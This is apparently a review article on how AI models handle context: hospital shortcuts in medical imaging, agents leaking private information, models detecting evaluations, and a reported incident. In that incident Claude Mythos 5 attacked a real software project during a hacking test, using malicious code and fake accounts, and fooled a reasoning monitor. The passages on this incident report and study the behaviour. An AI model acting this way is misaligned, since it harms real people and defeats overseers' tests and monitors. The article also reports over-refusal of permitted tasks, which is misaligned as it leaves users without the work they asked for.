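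Direct evidence shows that some AI models rely on which hospital a tissue image came from. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently classified clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) likewise traced errors in classifying cancers to images of other cancers from the same hospital. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, even the best models lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides that other institutions had stained.

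A scan can also show traces of treatment, such as the chest drain doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse, and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 for patients with drains and 0.770 for those without.

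For MedCLIP, a model trained on images and medical reports, the gap was much smaller (0.840 versus 0.812). Pedersen and colleagues still found signs in the model's later layers that it relied on drains, but they warn that the data was poor. Three of the five images they inspected showed drains that the labels had missed, and another collection included an image of a skull among its chest X-rays.

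### Training models to ignore the scanner

Kömen and colleagues measure reliance on the hospital with a robustness index. For each image, they find the images with the most similar features and count two kinds of neighbour:

robustness index = same tissue class, other hospital / (same tissue class, other hospital + other tissue class, same hospital)

An index of 1 means biology always outweighs the hospital, and 0 means the reverse. The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Standardising the images' colours and adjusting the features for each hospital reduced but did not eliminate the errors.

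Another approach is to train the foundation models further. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method using slides of 46 human tissue types, prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven machines. The model receives a small image of one spot and has to find the matching spot among 900 images, which all share one combination of stain and scanner that differs from the first image's. Because the stain and scanner are the same for every candidate, the model can identify the match only by the tissue.

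This raised the index in all seven models tested, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The developers used the index to choose which version of each model to keep, so these scores may be slightly inflated. However, average scores for predicting gene activity and classifying whole slides also improved in every model. Several models' confidence estimates became less accurate.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, gave ten models extra training that raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on most other tests. They work for a company, Waiv, and did not publish their method. One of the models, Phikon-v2, had grouped lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals largely by hospital, and its groups had no relation to the presence of cancer. After the extra training, which included no images from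 these hospitals, it grouped them mainly by whether the tissue contained cancer.

Simpler corrections can help too. In the study of soft-tissue tumours, adding a few slides stained elsewhere to the classifier's training data substantially reduced the loss of accuracy. For chest X-rays, *RoentMod* (2025) trained a model on real scans and on artificial versions of them with one disease added. This largely stopped the model from inferring one disease from signs of another, but the model then tended to miss a disease when a second one was present.

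The pathology methods depend on knowing which differences are irrelevant. Scanning the same piece of tissue on seven machines shows which differences come from the scanner. The error about asthma has no equivalent remedy, because nobody can treat the same pneumonia patient twice, once with intensive care and once without. Removing every trace of the hospital could also do harm, because hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment. For example, a scan that showed pneumonia was more likely to have come from Mount Sinai.

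### The same note under four labels

Models that read both images and text can also receive the source as a written label. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tested how such labels affected two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Each model first answered questions about medical images and explained its answers. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in each explanation, such as whether an abnormality was present, so that the text implied a different answer. The researchers asked each question again with the altered text, varying only the label in front of it. The table shows how often the models changed their answers to questions with a fixed set of options.

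| Label | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

Text attributed to the senior radiologist influenced MedGemma slightly more than text attributed to the student, by 3.6 percentage points, while LLaVA-Med showed no reliable difference between the two. LLaVA-Med was much less likely to follow text described as its own. Bhowal and colleagues interpret this as self-checking, but the prompt contained no earlier finding for the label to refer to, which may have made the text less credible.

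The position of the text could matter far more than its label. When the researchers inserted the altered explanation where the model's own reasoning normally goes, LLaVA-Med changed its answer 76% of the time and MedGemma 62%. The clinical content also mattered, since rewording an explanation without changing its meaning changed at most about 3% of answers.

Both models also followed the text when the image contradicted it. In a version where the models were told to trust the text, MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 72% with its original explanations to 48% with the altered ones. LLaVA-Med's fell from 58%, which was only a little better than guessing, to 52%. Judging the source's authority perfectly would not have prevented these errors, because the senior radiologist's note contained the same altered detail as the student's, and a model could detect the change only by checking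 the image.

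## Personal information and the purpose it was given for

A system can read a hospital record correctly and still do harm by sending it to the wrong person. A patient who tells her doctor about her epilepsy expects the doctor to use the diagnosis for her treatment and perhaps discuss it with a specialist. If her employer receives the same diagnosis, it serves a purpose she didn't share it for.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained the difference in 2004 with a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Under this theory, sharing information is proper when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from, so privacy is not the same as secrecy. The norms depend on five parts of a transfer: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the conditions. When the patient talks to her doctor, she is the sender and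 subject, the doctor is the recipient, the type is a diagnosis, and the condition is confidentiality. Sending the diagnosis to her employer breaks that condition. But if she asks her doctor to write to her employer so that she can stop driving for work, the conditions are different and the transfer is proper.

Sharing personal information is proper only when the recipient is the one who needs it. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) illustrates this with an online shopper's home address. After a purchase, it is proper to give the address to the shop's delivery team but not to its marketing team. It is also improper to give it to a courier who is discussing laptops with the shopper and has nothing to deliver. The researchers simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another asked for it. In the basic setup, the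 holder always shared with the right recipient and never with someone who had neither a need nor a suitable role. It gave in more often to people like the marketing team, where the need was real but the recipient was wrong, than to people like the courier.

### Sharing some facts and withholding others

An assistant with access to someone's messages, calendar and notes has to make this kind of decision whenever it writes to anyone. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on AgentCIBench, a set of 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace of six applications. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies list, but the supplies are on a shopping list that also contains personal items. In every scenario, the agent can see both the facts its message must include and the facts it must leave out.

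Goel and Gurevych count a task as completed if the message contains every required fact, and count a leak if the message contains any forbidden fact. On average, the agents completed 68.8% of tasks and leaked in 67.9% of them. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the tasks. The table shows six of them.

| Agent | Completed | Leaked | Refused | Leaked, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
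| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 19% | 42% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 46% | 15% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 83% | 3% | 85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 79% | 92% | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 98% | 0% | 98% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had similar leak rates for different reasons. Opus usually chose the right facts, whereas GPT-5.4 often refused the task.

Across all 15 agents, task completion and leaking had a correlation of 0.49, which is only weak evidence of a link with so few agents. Some link is expected, because an agent that copied everything it saw into the message would complete every task and leak every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores are close to that pattern, but Opus 4.7 completed most tasks without matching it.

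The leak rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automatic search generated the scenarios and favoured those in which other models had completed the task and leaked information. Goel and Gurevych therefore use the scores to rank agents, not to estimate how often users' information leaks.

In a smaller test, agents operated the applications themselves. Opus 4.7 produced a message or other output in only 14 of 50 scenarios and leaked information in six of those. In one, the user said Nora wanted a status update and asked the agent to send her "the remaining" items on a to-do list. Opus sent all 12 unfinished items, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. It followed the literal wording of the request but missed its purpose, much like the models that misread implied meaning in conversation.

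Goel and Gurevych tested a simple instruction that told three agents to name the recipient and the norms that applied to that recipient before writing. The average leak rate, excluding refusals, fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and completion rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. One of the three agents was GPT-5.4, so some of the improvement in completion may have come from fewer refusals. A separate model that removed private details from finished messages also reduced leaks, but completion fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter had no information about the message's purpose and deleted facts that the recipient needed.

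More recent agents still leak often. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving 11 applications. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to update a hiring manager about a job candidate and included a sensitive record from the candidate's background check. All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, but their leak rates ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5's rate rose to 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent program. The tasks were unusually difficult because Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that encouraged oversharing and kept only tasks on which an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked.

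The agents leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and US Social Security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. They seem to have learned that certain types of information are sensitive, though the type of information is only one of the five parts of a transfer. Even a hotel booking can be sensitive, depending on who will read it.

### Assistants that remember their user

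Memory makes the problem harder, because an assistant may learn a fact in one conversation and use it in another for a different purpose. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, invented ten users with an average of 147 remembered facts each. Models wrote messages on each user's behalf for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. A fact that was necessary in one message could be improper in another. For example, a user's high blood pressure belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser.

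The main measure is the share of a user's facts that a model ever reveals in a task where it should have withheld them. This share grows with use even if leaks are rare. A fact with a 1% chance of appearing in each message would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of appearing in at least one of 40 messages. GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote every message five times, the figure reached 25.1%.

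Mireshghallah and colleagues describe these leaks as arbitrary because the model revealed different facts in response to identical prompts, but the leaks seem to have been only partly arbitrary. If each of the five rounds had revealed 9.6% of the facts at random, the total would have been about 40%. If every round had revealed the same facts, the total would have been 9.6%. The actual total was between the two, so some facts must have been more likely to leak than others.

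Many leaks were about the right topic but included the wrong details. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts that the office needed, but it revealed 14% of those it should have left out. Other leaks had little to do with the task. One message to a landlord included the user's suspended nursing licence, and another to an emergency room included a withheld bonus of $3,500.

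With five attempts per message, GPT-4o revealed the fewest facts improperly (14.8%) but also included the fewest necessary ones (44%), which the researchers see as a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. However, GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B included about the same share of necessary facts (57% and 58%), while Qwen improperly revealed 69.1%, nearly three times GPT-5's share. A model can therefore become more discreet without becoming less useful. Telling GPT-5 to share only what was strictly necessary made it reveal fewer facts improperly, but it also left out more of the necessary ones. The instructions in AgentCIBench may have worked better because they gave agents a way to choose which facts to share.

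Further training can improve or worsen how models handle personal information. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that kept a 4-billion-parameter model below 5% on this measure after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before the extra training. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), models given harmless extra training in helpfulness became worse at telling necessary facts from facts that would be improper to share. Such a model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

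### Judging a transfer and making it

A model might leak personal information because it doesn't know the norm against sharing it, or because it knows the norm but doesn't apply it. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 493 cases of improper sharing. In one, John's calendar shows he is talking to other companies about a new job, and an agent is writing an email to John's manager. The researchers asked models whether sharing the information would be acceptable, and separately had them write the message.

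GPT-4 judged 97.6% of the cases correctly but leaked in 26.4% of its messages. Claude 3 Sonnet judged 99.8% correctly and leaked in 38.3%. An instruction to protect privacy lowered these leak rates by only one or two percentage points. The right answer to every judgment question was "no", so a model that objected to every transfer would have scored 100% on the judgments without understanding any of the norms.

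*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoided this problem by pairing each improper transfer with a proper one involving the same image. When asked about transfers an agent was about to make, GPT-4o judged 88.5% correctly and GPT-5 89.7%. GPT-4o's scores imply that it approved only about 10% of the improper transfers. But when it carried out the task itself, it leaked sensitive information from the text in 43.7% of the improper cases and from the image in 90.4%. GPT-5 leaked less than the other models.

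One likely reason for the gap is that a question such as "Is it acceptable to share this with John's manager?" identifies the fact and the recipient and suggests that there may be a problem. A request to write an email does none of this, so the model has to come up with the question itself. This would also explain why naming the recipient and the relevant norms first helped so much in AgentCIBench. It is unclear whether the gap is still as large in the leading models of late 2026, because Guo and colleagues measured only what agents did.

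Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked for privacy norms in the activations of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 500 pairs of short scenarios. The scenarios in each pair had the same subject and information but differed in the recipient and the conditions, which made sharing the information proper in one and improper in the other. Linear probes distinguished the two almost perfectly. The researchers then put Llama 3.1 8B in 200 role-play scenarios, half of which called for keeping a secret. The model leaked information in 42.5% of the 200. If all of these leaks occurred in the half that called for secrecy, it revealed 85 of 100 secrets.

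Wang and colleagues conclude that the models represent the norms but don't reliably follow them. The probes alone are weaker evidence that the models represent the norms than their accuracy suggests, because the scenarios came from templates. A probe could succeed by detecting typical recipients and conditions, even if the model didn't represent whether the transfer was proper. The best probe trained on the templates had an AUC of 0.84 on an existing privacy test. This is good evidence that the activations contain something more general, though the score is far from perfect.

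Changing the activations provides better evidence. Wang and colleagues found separate patterns in them for the type of information, the recipient and the conditions. Shifting the activations along all three reduced Llama's leaks from 42.5% to 5%, while shifting them along only one increased leaks. This fits the theory that no single part of a transfer determines whether it is proper. A model can also avoid leaks by refusing to share anything or producing nonsense, so the researchers separately measured how often the responses were appropriate.

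### Whose norms are in the answer key

All of these leak rates depend on who decides which transfers are improper, and people disagree about that. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that their labels may not suit every culture, organisation or user. If Nora is a close friend, the user may not mind her knowing about the vet. Shao and colleagues cover only norms from the United States.

The problem is clearest when information concerns several people. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on whether sharing material such as group photos and shared calendars was appropriate in various situations. The expected answer was always "no", and five models scored below 77%. The researchers wrote the situations as violations, but many people post group photos without asking everyone in them, so some of the "wrong" answers may reflect a different norm.

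To avoid disputed cases, Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label each fact from the perspectives of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it. They kept only unanimous labels, so about 56 of the 147 facts in an average task did not count towards the results. But because GPT-5 produced all three perspectives, their agreement may reflect its own assumptions. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested.

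Guo and colleagues used a similar check but also based their answer key on seven privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the US laws on health and education records. A language model compared each forbidden transfer with the text of the relevant law, and human reviewers largely agreed with the results. This gives the labels a basis outside the researchers' opinions. However, laws also differ between countries, and they don't cover everything people consider private. For example, sending Nora the whole to-do list probably breaks no law. Agents also violated broad legal provisions more often than narrow ones about health or credit records, and it is harder to say what a broad provision forbids.

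Another approach is to ask people. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) treats human judgment as part of what makes a transfer a violation, so the correct labels have to come from people. Its 599 annotators compared pairs of messages written by AI agents and marked the leaks. Two annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked information, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.56. In PrivacyLens, where people judged short descriptions of a transfer, the corrected figure was 0.79. People may find it easier to agree on a general norm than on whether a particular message breaks it, although the two groups judged different cases. A majority vote also can't show what an individual user would want.

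Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that no single privacy framework can suit every use of a general-purpose model. They examined 11 tools that protect what users send to a chatbot, all meant for general use, and recommend testing such tools separately for each setting. The same approach would suit agents, since tests set in a hospital and tests set among friends need different answer keys.

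Disagreement about norms cannot easily explain the gap between judging and acting, because the model's actions are compared with its own judgments. GPT-4o approved about 10% of the improper transfers in MPCI-Bench when asked to judge them separately, but it leaked information from the image in about 90%. In at least 80% of these cases, it therefore leaked information from an image that it had judged wrong to send.

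## Whether a situation is a test or real

Whether a situation is a test is also part of its context. The people in these privacy tests are invented, and a model that recognised this might share more than it would in real use, because nobody could get hurt, or less, because it expected to be graded. Similarly, "Get into this network and find the hidden file" describes an exercise if somebody built the network for practice, and a crime if it belongs to a company that knows nothing about it. The model has to infer which is true from its input, starting from a prior, as it does with the order of day and month in a date.

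A model that mistakes a real situation for a test may harm people it believes are not real. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may refuse a legitimate exercise, and the testers will then underestimate what it can do. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that correctly recognising a test can also spoil the result. The model might behave well only because someone is checking, behave badly because it expects no consequences, or deliberately underperform. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness.

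### Sorting records of tests and real use

Li and colleagues collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Some were chats and others were longer agent tasks, mostly coding. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A record's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test.

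The main measure is AUROC, another name for the AUC used for the X-ray networks. Here it is the probability that a random test record gets a higher score than a random record of real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. It was higher for newer models within each company's line, rising from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's. Anthropic's rose the most, but from a small model to a large one, so size may explain part of the increase.

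Needham and colleagues made the earlier measurement in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, it used 1,000 records from 61 sources, and the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work. The change from 0.83 to 0.89 is not a reliable measure of progress, because the two studies used different records and questions. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and asked every model those five. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the records to choose the best questions for each model, and found that using a fixed set instead could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

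Even a high AUROC would not make a model's test flags reliable in ordinary use, where tests are rare. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 15% of real conversations (these numbers are invented). A flagged conversation then has an 84% chance of being a test if half of all conversations are tests, but only about a 0.5% chance if one in a thousand is. The right prior probability of a test also depends on where the model is running, since a model on a testing institute's computers is nearly always being tested.

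### Clues from style and format

Part of the models' apparent skill at recognizing tests may be sensitivity to style, which also influenced them more than role tags did when they had to tell who wrote a text. Li and colleagues took records of real coding sessions with six models and had each model rate how much every session resembled a test, with higher scores meaning more like a test. Because all the sessions were real, the scores should not have depended on which model wrote the replies. But sessions with Claude Opus averaged 0.41, those with GPT 0.53 and those with Gemini 0.60. Which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. After further analysis, Li and colleagues attributed this mainly to the models' style and less to the users' choice of tasks.

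This is the same problem as with the chest X-rays, where a network could rank patients by recognising their hospital. If one model wrote most of the test records and another wrote most of the real ones, a reader could separate them by style alone. The bias can also hide a model's skill at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues collected new test records from each model they assessed. A Claude model would therefore compare tests in Claude's style, which looks like real use, with real sessions partly in styles that look like tests. Replacing the last few messages of a session with the assessed model's own didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using real sessions from the same family of models, and apply a small statistical correction where there are too few of these sessions.

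Format can mislead a model in a similar way. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 500 of the chats Needham and colleagues had collected. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with a human baseline of 0.819. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

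Nayan and colleagues then used 5,733 prompts that separated format from purpose. Some test questions looked like casual messages, and some requests from real use looked like benchmark questions. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. It and a Gemma model scored above 0.9 on tests in benchmark format but near zero on real requests in the same format, so they were recognising a prompt's format and barely detecting its purpose. The new prompts may also have been harder in other ways. These models are also far smaller than the ones in EvalDetectBench, and nobody has run the same check on those larger models.

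Models can classify an interaction as a test even when they are told that they are in real use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several models a system prompt saying that they were deployed, followed by a programming question and a paragraph in the style of either a researcher or an ordinary user. The models still classified 15–55% of the interactions as tests. The researcher's style, with its technical terms and citations, raised the rate by 13–27%.

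Baek and colleagues conclude that models have an innate awareness of tests that survives such a prompt. The models that disbelieved the prompt were right, since they were in an experiment. But the experiment included no real users for comparison, so it can't show whether the models detected something artificial or would have been just as suspicious of anybody. The same doubt applies to the finding that versions of models that reason in writing answered "test" 9 to 31 percentage points more often. Nayan and colleagues found that reasoning did not reliably help models distinguish tests from real situations. Both results could be correct, because a model can become more suspicious without becoming more accurate.

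Models can become more cautious when told that a situation is real, not only when told that it is a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 of their models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Describing a request as hypothetical made a few models much more compliant, one of them by 30 percentage points.

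### A real project in a simulated exercise

In July 2026, a model acted against real people during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The exercise required an agent to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, nine with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

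In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to avoid using the open internet against others or deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its limits. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

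During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and stated that they were simulated. It was right that it was in a test, and the network was simulated, but the software project and its maintainer were real. EvalDetectBench labels each record as either test or real use, so a model could score perfectly on it and still make this mistake.

### Replays with the facts corrected

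In the institute's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of earlier steps with a summary to keep the model's input from growing too long. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue from the edited summary, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the situation.

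With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the task. But even with all 16, it continued in every one of 25 replays. "Continued" here means that it prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action.

When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays, down from all 25. Three is still worrying, although operators would normally put such an order in their own instructions, where it might carry more weight than in a summary. The drop also shows that the model could read the summary and change course when given an order, although 16 statements of fact had not made it do so.

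The original attack was repeatable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same runs independently. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

### Misreading the context or disregarding it

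If Mythos 5 attacked only because it misread the context, correcting the facts should have stopped it. Correction did work, at least in part, with an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which its models had reached real systems during hacking exercises, after prompts wrongly told them they had no internet access. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

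Mythos 5 was also involved in one of those incidents. Making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on its actions there, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Several times, it had responded to signs that the system was real by noting that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated, which means it had stopped treating the difference as relevant to its choice.

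There is also good evidence that models misread context. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was planted. But many real programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't help distinguish a planted target from a real one. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial.

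All of the invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the wish to complete a task influences how a model reads the evidence. One-sided errors could also come from an honest but strong prior, because a model in a hacking exercise has good grounds to expect simulated targets. But a prior alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models in the same position, or why it described the maintainer as simulated more often the longer it worked, without new evidence. In the earlier incident, Anthropic similarly found that fresh copies of Mythos 5, when shown the results of single steps, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the task. However, the comparison isn't quite fair because the fresh copies lacked the preceding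 context, including the false statement about internet access.

The model may also never have considered the question. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, only 11–57% of the replays with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This resembles the gap between judging and sharing in the privacy tests, where a direct question may also have prompted models to consider an issue that the task did not. The gap between what models said and what they did also depends on the question. Six of seven models often continued in situations where they said that the attack would cause harm, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

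The replays were themselves simulations, which makes them weaker evidence than a real situation would be. A model that noticed this could say that the attack would harm a real person, because the summary implied it, and still go ahead because it knew that no real person was involved. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison for this reason. The problem is less serious for Mythos 5, which had already attacked a real person. A model's statements about its situation are also uncertain evidence of what it has inferred. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation, but later withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

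Disregarding the context still explains the replays better than misreading it does, because the clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions. In the original run, the model probably did both, and its effort to finish the task may have led to its bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. Misreading would be a poor excuse anyway. If a well-calibrated model attacked whenever it was 95% sure its target was simulated, about 5% of its attacks would be on real people. Models also mistake real work for a simulation outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that found signs of such reasoning in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

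A model's false account of its situation can also mislead a monitor checking its work. Anthropic tested new monitoring software on records of its earlier incidents. The software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of recklessness or sabotage. It missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the software to conclude that the environment was simulated. Other safeguards that Anthropic tested would have blocked the attack.

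### Why lower attack rates are hard to interpret

To find out how common such behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and outsiders the model was not allowed to attack. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not try, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
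|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate can have several causes. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might have attacked in an easier setting. Opus 4.8 often filled its context window before the challenge ended. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

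Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their conduct. The institute could not tell whether they had become better behaved, better at recognising such tests, or both. Mythos 5 suspected a test of its conduct in only 2% of the institute's challenges, so its 60% attack rate is easier to take at face value than the near-zero rates of its successors. The setting also matters, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time in Anthropic's replication of its own earlier incident, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

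## What to do when the origin or purpose of data is unclear

The researchers who replayed the hacking exercise knew which facts the model lacked and could add them to its input. Someone who gives an assistant an old spreadsheet or a forwarded email often doesn't know the missing facts. The assistant can ask a person who does, the people who made the data can write the facts down, and software can sometimes check where a message came from. These steps help, but the model may still not use the information.

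### Asking

A request is underspecified when the right answer depends on something the user hasn't said. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?", where the answer may change if the user is pregnant or has high blood pressure. The researchers examined 3,580 requests from five widely used chatbot benchmarks and classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete. Open-ended requests don't always call for a clarifying question, so the 18% classed as incomplete is probably closer to the share where a model should consider asking one.

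In such benchmarks, a judge usually sees a request and two answers and picks the better one. If the request is underspecified, the judge has to guess who the user is and what they need. Malaviya and colleagues had a language model write follow-up questions and answers that supplied this missing context, and gave them to the judges. If the user wants help with a pumpkin pie, for example, the context might be that it must be gluten-free and serve eight to ten people.

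They compared three arrangements, using three pairs of models and 1,881 requests. In the first, neither the answering models nor the judges saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it, which showed what kind of user a model's default answer suits. In the third, both saw it. Context raised agreement between judges by 3 to 10 percentage points and sometimes changed which model won. The judges' written reasons also referred less to style and more to correctness and the user's needs. The default answers, which models give when users say nothing about themselves, best suited Western users with high incomes, young or middle-aged adults, and people with a basic understanding of the subject.

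This shows that missing context matters, but not whether a model would notice that it is missing, because the researchers supplied the questions and the answers. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The human checks are still useful for designing an assistant that asks users for missing context. People considered 76% of the generated questions important, so if an assistant asked them all, about one in four would waste the user's time. They judged only 75% of the sets of possible answers to be complete, which is a good reason to let users type their own.

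There is less evidence on whether models ask clarifying questions at the right time, and it isn't encouraging. In the block-building game, GPT-5.1 hardly ever asked and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always did. Benchmarks may encourage models to answer without asking. A judge who sees a single exchange may prefer a full answer over a clarifying question, because the question leaves the work undone. Training a model on such judgments would then teach it to guess. Judges who knew the user's circumstances could at least mark down a confident guess that was wrong.

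The game's scoring suggests a general rule. If p is the probability that the best guess is right, L is the cost of a wrong guess and c is the cost of a question, and the answer to the question would settle the matter, then a system should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

In the game, L was 20 points and c was 5, so the rule gives a threshold of p = 75%. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, L is zero and there is no reason to ask. For example, someone who needs the total rent for 2026 doesn't need to know whether 03/04/2026 is in March or April.

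### Documenting

If the people who make a dataset write down its origin and purpose, later users don't each have to ask. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet a manufacturer supplies with an electronic component. In it, the creators would explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it.

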